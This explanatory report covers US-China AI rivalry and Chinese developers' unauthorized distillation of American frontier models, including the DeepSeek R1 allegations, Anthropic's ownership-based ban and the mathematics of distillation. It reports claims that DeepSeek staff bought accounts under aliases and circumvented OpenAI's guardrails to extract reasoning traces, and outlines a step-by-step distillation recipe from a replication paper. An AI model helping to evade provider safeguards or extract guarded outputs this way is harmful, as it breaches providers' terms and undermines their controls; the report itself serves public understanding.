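# US-China AI Competition and Chinese Firms' Access to American Frontier Models

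## The American and Chinese developers and what access to a model means

The strongest AI models come from a few American companies, which close them to most users in China. Chinese developers have still gained access to them and trained their own systems on the models' answers. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from university experiments into mainstream industry. The American companies object that it breaks their terms of use, and some members of Congress call it theft. Chinese officials defend it as a standard way of developing AI.

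The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

### The companies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT app that runs on them, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. All three sell access to their models. A person can pay a monthly subscription for the app. A business can pay for the API, which lets its own software send requests to the model and receive answers, and is charged by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the requests and answers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more directly on these fees than Google does, since Google also earns money from advertising and cloud computing.

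Seven Chinese developers are relevant to this report, and two of them are parts of very large technology groups. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models and rents out cloud servers on which customers can run them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. It earns its money mainly from advertising and mostly keeps its best models closed.

The other five are younger and smaller. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a far lower reported cost. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, which are strong at coding and long tasks that involve other software. MiniMax works in much the same areas. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong. StepFun is a Shanghai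 start-up. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

Since January 2025, Z.AI has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods and technology only under licence. A panel of US agencies also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In the joint advisory of 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on American models' answers on an industrial scale. The advisory names six of the seven developers, all except ByteDance. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charge as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence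 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The Chinese firms also sell API access, but at lower prices. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models. In August, after OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, a commentary in Fortune (2026) still put the cost per task of DeepSeek's V4 Flash 60 percent below Luna's, though Luna scored one index point higher. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers being less willing to pay for software, and adds that the Chinese government subsidises API use and buys model licences outright. Investigators for the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), who worked jointly with the House's select committee on China, write that the leading Chinese developers run heavy losses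 and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

### Open and closed weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that training adjusts the weights until the system predicts text well, and that they hold much of what the model has learned. American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can use Claude, for example, without receiving a copy of it. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with strong enough hardware can download it, run it privately and alter it.

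A fully open-source release would include the training data and code as well as the weights, but Luong points out that most Chinese models called open come with only the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree, partly for this reason.

The American preference for closed weights follows largely from cost. The leading laboratories have bet on scale because models have been found to improve predictably as they grow and as developers train them with more data and computing power. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. (The Chinese figure is uncertain, and Bank of America put it as high as $98 billion.) A company that has spent money on training at this scale wants to earn it back,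 and publishing the weights would give competitors the product. Meta was the notable exception for some years, with its Llama models.

Chinese firms had other reasons to release their models openly. They started behind and had less money, and a free model that programmers can adapt will win users who would not pay for a weaker one. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He also said that American companies earn far more from their models directly. But open release appeals to a firm that is short of chips, because customers who run Qwen on their own servers don't use Alibaba's. After DeepSeek's success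 with R1, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax moved towards open release within months, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Even Baidu, the search company, which had favoured closed models for years, began to publish some of its own.

Observers disagree about how far the state is behind this approach. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Xi Jinping praised open source at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The House investigators see a deliberate plan to make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology and then charge them for it. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they note that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. ChinaTalk's *China's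 AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, argues instead that business pressure was turning Chinese laboratories towards closed models and that the government was unlikely to spend the billions needed to stop them. The tighter licences alone are weak evidence of a plan, because a company that loses money every quarter would write them without any instruction from Beijing. Luong leaves open whether the approach began as a strategy or as a way of coping with too few chips.

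### Four kinds of access

"Access" to American AI can refer to four things a Chinese firm might do, which differ in what the firm obtains and which rule, if any, it breaks. People often conflate them in public debate.

Programmers at a software company in Shanghai might use Claude to repair their code. Anthropic does not serve China, so they would probably go through a transfer station, a reseller that relays requests from barred regions. They would get only the repaired code, and they would break the rule on who may be a customer.

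The company may also save large numbers of the questions and answers and use them to train its own model. This is called distillation, with the American model as the "teacher" and the company's model as the "student". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, although the company never sees the teacher's weights. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it, often on their own models. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict this for anyone without permission. Distillation that breaches such terms is called unauthorized distillation. US officials call it "adversarial distillation", and the companies call it a "distillation attack".

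To steal Claude's weights, a thief would have to break into Anthropic's servers or recruit someone inside, and copy the file. The thief would then have the model itself and could run it without an account or anyone watching. The American charges against DeepSeek and the others are about answers obtained through accounts, not copied weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also mentions a case closer to weight theft, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

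Finally, the company may build its own model and rent the chips to train it. For example, it might pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on Nvidia processors that it could not import into China. This gives it computing power but no access to an American model. Such chips were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). For years US rules restricted the shipment of chips much more effectively than their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop firms from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third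 countries.

The dispute is about training on a model's outputs. Ordinary use matters because a firm must be able to query a model before it can collect its answers, and because providers have trouble telling ordinary use from distillation. A request from a programmer with a bug can look the same as one from a distiller. The chip trade has separate rules and enforcement, but documents about distillation often discuss it too. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), for example, announces a single investigation into smuggled chips and distilled models.

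### Chips, answers and American concerns

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the export to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it added further controls in 2023. The US government hoped to keep a lead in AI and to keep American technology out of China's armed forces. Training frontier models takes enormous numbers of these chips. Nvidia makes the best ones, and Chinese factories cannot yet make comparable chips in quantity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who called the shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". It also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

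A laboratory in that position has to get more out of every hour of computing. Chinese developers have responded partly through engineering. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and number formats that trade a little precision for a smaller model. Using answers from another firm's model also saves computing, because that firm has already paid for the training behind them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query, since the American model solves a difficult problem once and the Chinese team keeps the solution and trains a local system on it. The team still needs chips to train the local system, however, and distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

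Chinese developers seem to have felt both shortages in the autumn of 2026. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. Both details come from unnamed people whom Reuters interviewed for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

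American officials and companies have three concerns about distillation. First, Chinese firms that acquire frontier skills at a fraction of the cost could wipe out the lead that lets American developers recover their investment. Second, taking answers in bulk against the provider's terms may be intellectual property theft. Commerce Department officials gave Chinese regulators this warning about some of this activity at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Third, dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons development, could reach a rival state's military and intelligence services without safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests).

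### Main events since January 2025

- **16 January 2025:** BIS adds Z.AI, then Zhipu, to the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and a White House adviser says there is evidence that it distilled OpenAI's models.
- **April 2025:** The House select committee on China calls unlawful distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely", as HSToday reported.
- **August 2025:** China's State Council issues its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy.
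- **September 2025:** Anthropic bars companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.
- **January 2026:** The Trump administration eases its review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report distillation campaigns, and Anthropic names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.
- **16 April 2026:** The House select committee publishes its investigation of chip smuggling and distillation.
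- **23 April 2026:** The White House accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models.
- **June 2026:** News emerges that the administration has held back the Entity List addition of DeepSeek.
- **July 2026:** US and Chinese officials discuss distillation in Chengdu, without concrete commitments.
- **8 September 2026:** The NSA, CISA and the FBI publish the joint advisory.
- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule on rented computing takes effect.
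- **20 November 2026:** Two House committees report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.
- **26 November 2026:** Reuters reports that GLM-5.5 is late and may slip from December into 2027.

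## The 2025 dispute: DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms

### OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI did not officially offer its models in China, but until the summer of 2024 it did little to keep Chinese programmers out. Shi reported in *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (2024) that OpenAI listed 188 countries and regions where it supported access to its API, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Programmers there connected anyway. OpenAI refused requests when it detected a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, but it had enforced its limits only lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

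On 24 June 2024 OpenAI e-mailed users that it would take additional measures from 9 July against API traffic from unsupported places. These included Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI) posted notices encouraging developers to switch to the two companies' models. Chen expected the block to hurt Chinese companies building services on OpenAI's models (*OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*).

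The block was based on location, so it could stop a request that arrived from Shanghai, but a Chinese company could still get access by opening an account through an office abroad, as could a user who hid their location well enough. The first accusation against DeepSeek concerns activity in the autumn of 2024, when the block was already in force.

### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. To save computing, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full training time as 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

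R1 followed in January 2025, adding reasoning training to V3's base model. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of that training until September 2025, in the revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
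| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reasoning training, including a trial model | 142,000 | $284,000 |
| R1: creation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek stated plainly that the V3 figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and, because it prices the chips at a notional rent, what DeepSeek paid for them. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, cited reports that the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, and $5.6 million spread across that many would come to about $93 each.

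Within those limits the figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas that relate a model's size and data to the computing it needs, and estimates that training V3 took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price for computing. Press reports often compare DeepSeek's costs with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million (quoted in TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*). Altman gave no breakdown, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two figures cover the same things.

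The low cost added to suspicions of distillation, but it's poor evidence either way. Chip-hours depend on a model's size and how much text it processes, not on who or what wrote the text. If distillation saved DeepSeek money, most of the saving would be in the experiments and hand-made examples that the $5.6 million excludes.

The price became news because R1 performed so well. It solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. It came slightly behind o1 in competitive programming and further behind on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because, it said, the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China.

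On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold AI-linked technology stocks, including Nvidia's, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Nvidia depends on AI developers' growing demand for chips, and R1 seemed to show that developers could manage with far fewer. Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9 percent on Tuesday, then fell 2.7 percent when the market opened on Wednesday.

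### The allegation of January 2025

The day after the sell-off, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models", but he did not describe the evidence. On Wednesday, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* noted that the Financial Times had also reported the investigation, and mocked the complaint because OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work.

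Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI about the activity. The sources said that it could have broken OpenAI's terms of service, or that the group could have been evading limits on how much data it could obtain.

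OpenAI was at first more cautious than Sacks. In an early version of the story, published by The Spokesman-Review as *Microsoft probing If DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data*, OpenAI said that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distill leading American models. In Bloomberg's final version, it said more specifically that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", a much weaker claim than Sacks's "substantial evidence". Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply.

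Outsiders could not check the accusation because the accusers released no account names, numbers of requests or sample prompts, and did not explain how Microsoft had connected the individuals to DeepSeek. To show that R1 owed its abilities to OpenAI, they would have had to establish that the account holders worked for DeepSeek, that DeepSeek trained on what they collected, and that this training made a real difference to the model. The public evidence concerned only the account holders, and Microsoft's researchers were unsure even about them. V3 and R1 came out within months of the activity, which fits the accusation but is circumstantial evidence.

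DeepSeek's use of the word "distilled" caused some confusion. The distilled models in its R1 paper are small Qwen and Llama models, with R1 as their teacher. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared for R1. Their training does not show whether R1 itself was distilled from an American model.

### The House report of April 2025

On 16 April 2025 the House select committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which gave more detail on how DeepSeek had allegedly gained access to American models. Industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees circumvented the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning.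 A reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, can teach a student model how to approach a problem as well as the answer itself. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses.

The committee's leaders presented the finding with different degrees of confidence. The chairman's announcement, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states as fact that DeepSeek trained its model on material unlawfully obtained from American models. The Democrats' version, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), calls this likely. The Democrats' wording is more accurate because the report itself used hedged language.

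OpenAI can inspect its own logs, so its testimony deserves some weight, and it was much more specific than anything the company had said in January. But OpenAI was competing with DeepSeek, and the public did not see the account records behind its conclusions. CTech reported that OpenAI's statement to the committee also drew on observations of R1 itself. Such observations are hard to interpret because a model can come to resemble OpenAI's models by training on ordinary web pages where people have posted ChatGPT's answers.

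On the charge about grading, DeepSeek's paper discloses that the company used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to judge R1's answers on two public benchmarks, as the benchmarks' standard procedure calls for. This kind of grading measures an existing model. Using OpenAI's models to decide which answers went into R1's training would be far more serious, but the paper describes using automatic checks and judgments by DeepSeek's own V3 for that purpose.

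Much of the House report dealt with other issues, including the flow of users' data to China and the origin of DeepSeek's chips. The committee asked Nvidia to name every customer in 11 Asian countries that had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, its chairman, John Moolenaar, later wrote that Nvidia's internal documents showed "extensive technical support" for DeepSeek. If so, Nvidia's help explains part of DeepSeek's efficiency, and distillation explains less of it. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek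 of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, arguing against reducing the company's success to theft and propaganda.

### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

DeepSeek did not address the accusation in any detail until 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on the web and so would have taken in any AI-generated text already there.

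In the appendix to the R1 paper, DeepSeek writes that it trained V3's base model on plain web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data (text produced by a model). However, it had noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model might have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it "did not intentionally include" OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of this training.

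Its stronger argument is the account of how R1 learned to reason. DeepSeek first built a trial model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct. In the simplest case a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (The full scheme also rewarded the right format.) The training method, called group relative policy optimization, then compared each answer with the other 15:

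advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. The calculation uses no other model's answers. During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, nearly as high as R1's later score.

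R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages that did use written examples. A company distilling OpenAI's models could have included their answers among these examples. According to the paper, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples from R1-Zero itself, kept those that were correct and readable, used V3 to tidy them up and had people check the results. About 600,000 later examples came from an intermediate version of R1. Another 200,000, on subjects such as writing and translation, came partly from the material used to tune V3.

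Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method was probably good enough without them. The replications establish that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's reasoning traces. Only the training data, which DeepSeek has not published, could show whether it used any. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic of the *Nature* article, objects to this lack of transparency.

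Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* pointed out that OpenAI may also have contributed through the base model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero therefore needed a base model that could already solve some hard problems, and DeepSeek attributes this ability to the many worked solutions in the base model's training data. Some of those solutions may have come from ChatGPT. DeepSeek gives V3's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so any ChatGPT text in the training data would have come from OpenAI's older models, not its reasoning models.

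The two sides' accounts could both be largely true. DeepSeek employees may have collected OpenAI's outputs through disguised accounts, as OpenAI testified, even if R1's reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's denial to the referees concerned copied reasoning examples and did not rule out other uses of the accounts. The company has also defended distillation as a technique, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s report on the *Nature* paper.

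### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the success of DeepSeek's R1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). In September 2025 the company changed its terms of service. Its announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is dated 4 September, and most of the press reported it on the 5th.

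Anthropic's terms had long prohibited the use of Claude in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using it, often through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud service, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

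For example, a games company in Shenzhen might own all of a studio in Singapore, where Anthropic sells Claude. Under the old terms, the studio could buy access like any other local business because its programmers worked in a supported country. If they passed Claude's answers to colleagues in Shenzhen, Anthropic would have seen only requests from Singapore. Under the new terms, the studio may not use Claude, even if nobody in Shenzhen sees the output.

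The rule is harder to apply when ownership is indirect. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 70 percent of a Cayman Islands holding company, which in turn owns 70 percent of the studio. Multiplying the two stakes gives 49 percent, just under the threshold, yet the Shenzhen company has a majority at each step and can in practice direct the studio. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how to count indirect stakes. The broader wording about control would probably bar the studio anyway, since it covers more than majority ownership.

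| Customer | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai office of an American company | Barred | Barred |
| Singapore studio, wholly owned from Shenzhen | Allowed | Barred |
| Singapore studio, 70 percent owned by a holding company that is 70 percent owned from Shenzhen | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Singapore studio, 20 percent owned from Shenzhen and independently run | Allowed | Allowed |

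Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. A subsidiary with access to Claude might therefore build applications that serve China's military. Anthropic also gave a reason that is both commercial and strategic, writing that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI "through techniques like distillation" and then compete with American and allied firms.

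An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that some customers would go to competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The sum gives an idea of how large the loophole was, because it came from Chinese-owned companies that had been paying for Claude.

Semafor called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, overlooking OpenAI's block in 2024. An expert quoted by TRT World more accurately described the rule as the first formal and public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company. The ownership test was new. OpenAI's 2024 restrictions depended on where a request came from, and Google likewise offered its Gemini API only in listed regions, which excluded mainland China. In September 2025, the Singapore studio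 could have cancelled Claude and bought a similar model from either company.

### Ownership as a test of state control

One objection to the rule is that share ownership is a poor guide to which companies the Chinese state controls. A private games company in Shenzhen, for example, may have a Singapore studio that does nothing more sensitive than animation. The studio loses a useful tool because its parent is headquartered in China, and it will probably turn to another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the absence of American chatbots had already spurred the growth of Chinese models.

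Anthropic's argument requires only that Beijing can pressure the parent company and that the parent can give orders to the studio, which need not itself be an arm of the state. Majority ownership is good evidence that the parent can give orders, because a majority owner can usually replace the managers. Under the rule, Anthropic assumes that Beijing can pressure every Chinese company, large or small. A supplier has practical reasons to accept that assumption, since company registers often show who owns a firm, but outsiders cannot observe what an intelligence service might one day demand of it. A case-by-case review would treat harmless firms more fairly, but Anthropic would have to investigate each customer's relations with a foreign government.

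The objection is stronger for the firms that the rule misses. The Chinese state can press a company that is only 20 percent Chinese-owned if its engineers or their families live in China. The test also depends on knowing who owns the customer. If the testimony to the House committee is right, DeepSeek's employees bought their accounts under aliases and paid through foreign banks. An ownership test would not have stopped them unless Anthropic could discover who they were, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement how it would check. State hackers, like those Anthropic accused in November 2025 of using Claude for espionage, have even less reason to reveal who they work for.

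The rule is therefore most effective against open commercial use by Chinese groups with foreign subsidiaries. It gives Anthropic clear grounds to close such an account once it learns who owns the customer. It also removes an easy source of model answers for any group that was distilling under its own name, though determined distillers had other ways to get access.

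## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. A large model costs a lot to run, so its developer trains a small one to behave like it, with full access to the large model's calculations. A Chinese company that queries GPT or Claude gets only the text of the answers, so it has to use a form of distillation that works from that text alone.

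### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A neural network that classifies images gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. It may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. These small probabilities contain a lot of information about how the network generalises, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out. The student therefore learns to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities.

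A language model makes the same kind of choice each time it writes a token, but from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Suppose a teacher model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". To keep the arithmetic short, the example below has only three candidates, with invented scores.

| Next word | Teacher's raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 94.6% | 56.9% |
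| Sydney | 5 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Melbourne | 3 | 0.6% | 16.3% |

Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out, so the other candidates hardly affect the training. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. At T = 4, the student can learn much more easily that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. The formulas are:

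teacher: p(k) = exp(v(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(v(j) ÷ T)

student: q(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j) ÷ T)

loss = λ × T² × [−Σ p(k) log q(k)] + (1 − λ) × [−log q₁(c)]

Here k is one candidate, v(k) and z(k) are the teacher's and the student's raw scores for it, and Σ sums over all candidates. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second bracket uses the correct answer c, where the trainers know it, and q₁(c) is the student's probability for that answer at the ordinary temperature of 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two brackets. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much more weight on the teacher's probabilities than on the correct answers. Raising the temperature weakens the first bracket's effect on the student by a factor of roughly T²,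 or 16 at T = 4, and multiplying by T² corrects for this.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

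### Training on text alone

A customer of a closed model can't use this loss, because the API does not supply the probabilities it needs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The customer sees "Canberra" and has no way of knowing that Sydney came second. What developers do instead is save the teacher's answer and train the student to predict it, one token at a time:

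loss = −Σ log q(y(t) | x, y(1) … y(t−1))

In this formula, x is the question, y(t) is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. The sum covers every token in the answer. If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 60 percent, that token adds 0.51 to the loss, and at 90 percent it adds 0.11. This is the ordinary way to fine-tune a language model on examples, and the calculation would be the same if a person had written the answers. Interconnects prefers the name "synthetic data" for training on another model's answers.

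If a team asked the teacher the same question thousands of times, and the teacher sampled its words according to its probabilities, "Sydney" would appear in about 5 percent of the answers. The average text loss would then equal the probability-matching loss at T = 1. But each answer costs money, so a team normally buys one or a few per question and learns the teacher's likely choice and little about the alternatives.

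### What developers ask a teacher for

Chinese researchers have published several accounts of distilling American models, and the Reuters review carried by AsiaOne describes three of them. One covers a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes that project in enough detail to follow step by step.

The researchers began with olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept those with numerical answers and dropped those that relied on images, asked for proofs or lacked a labelled answer. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B to accustom it to this style. A second round of fine-tuning used answers from OpenAI's o1 series. To see whether the training helped outside mathematics, the team selected about 5,000 of these answers that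 contained reflection and self-correction, and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese. They fine-tuned a different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the originals and translations, 10,750 examples in total. A footnote in the paper cites OpenAI's terms of use and describes the distillation as "strictly for research purposes".

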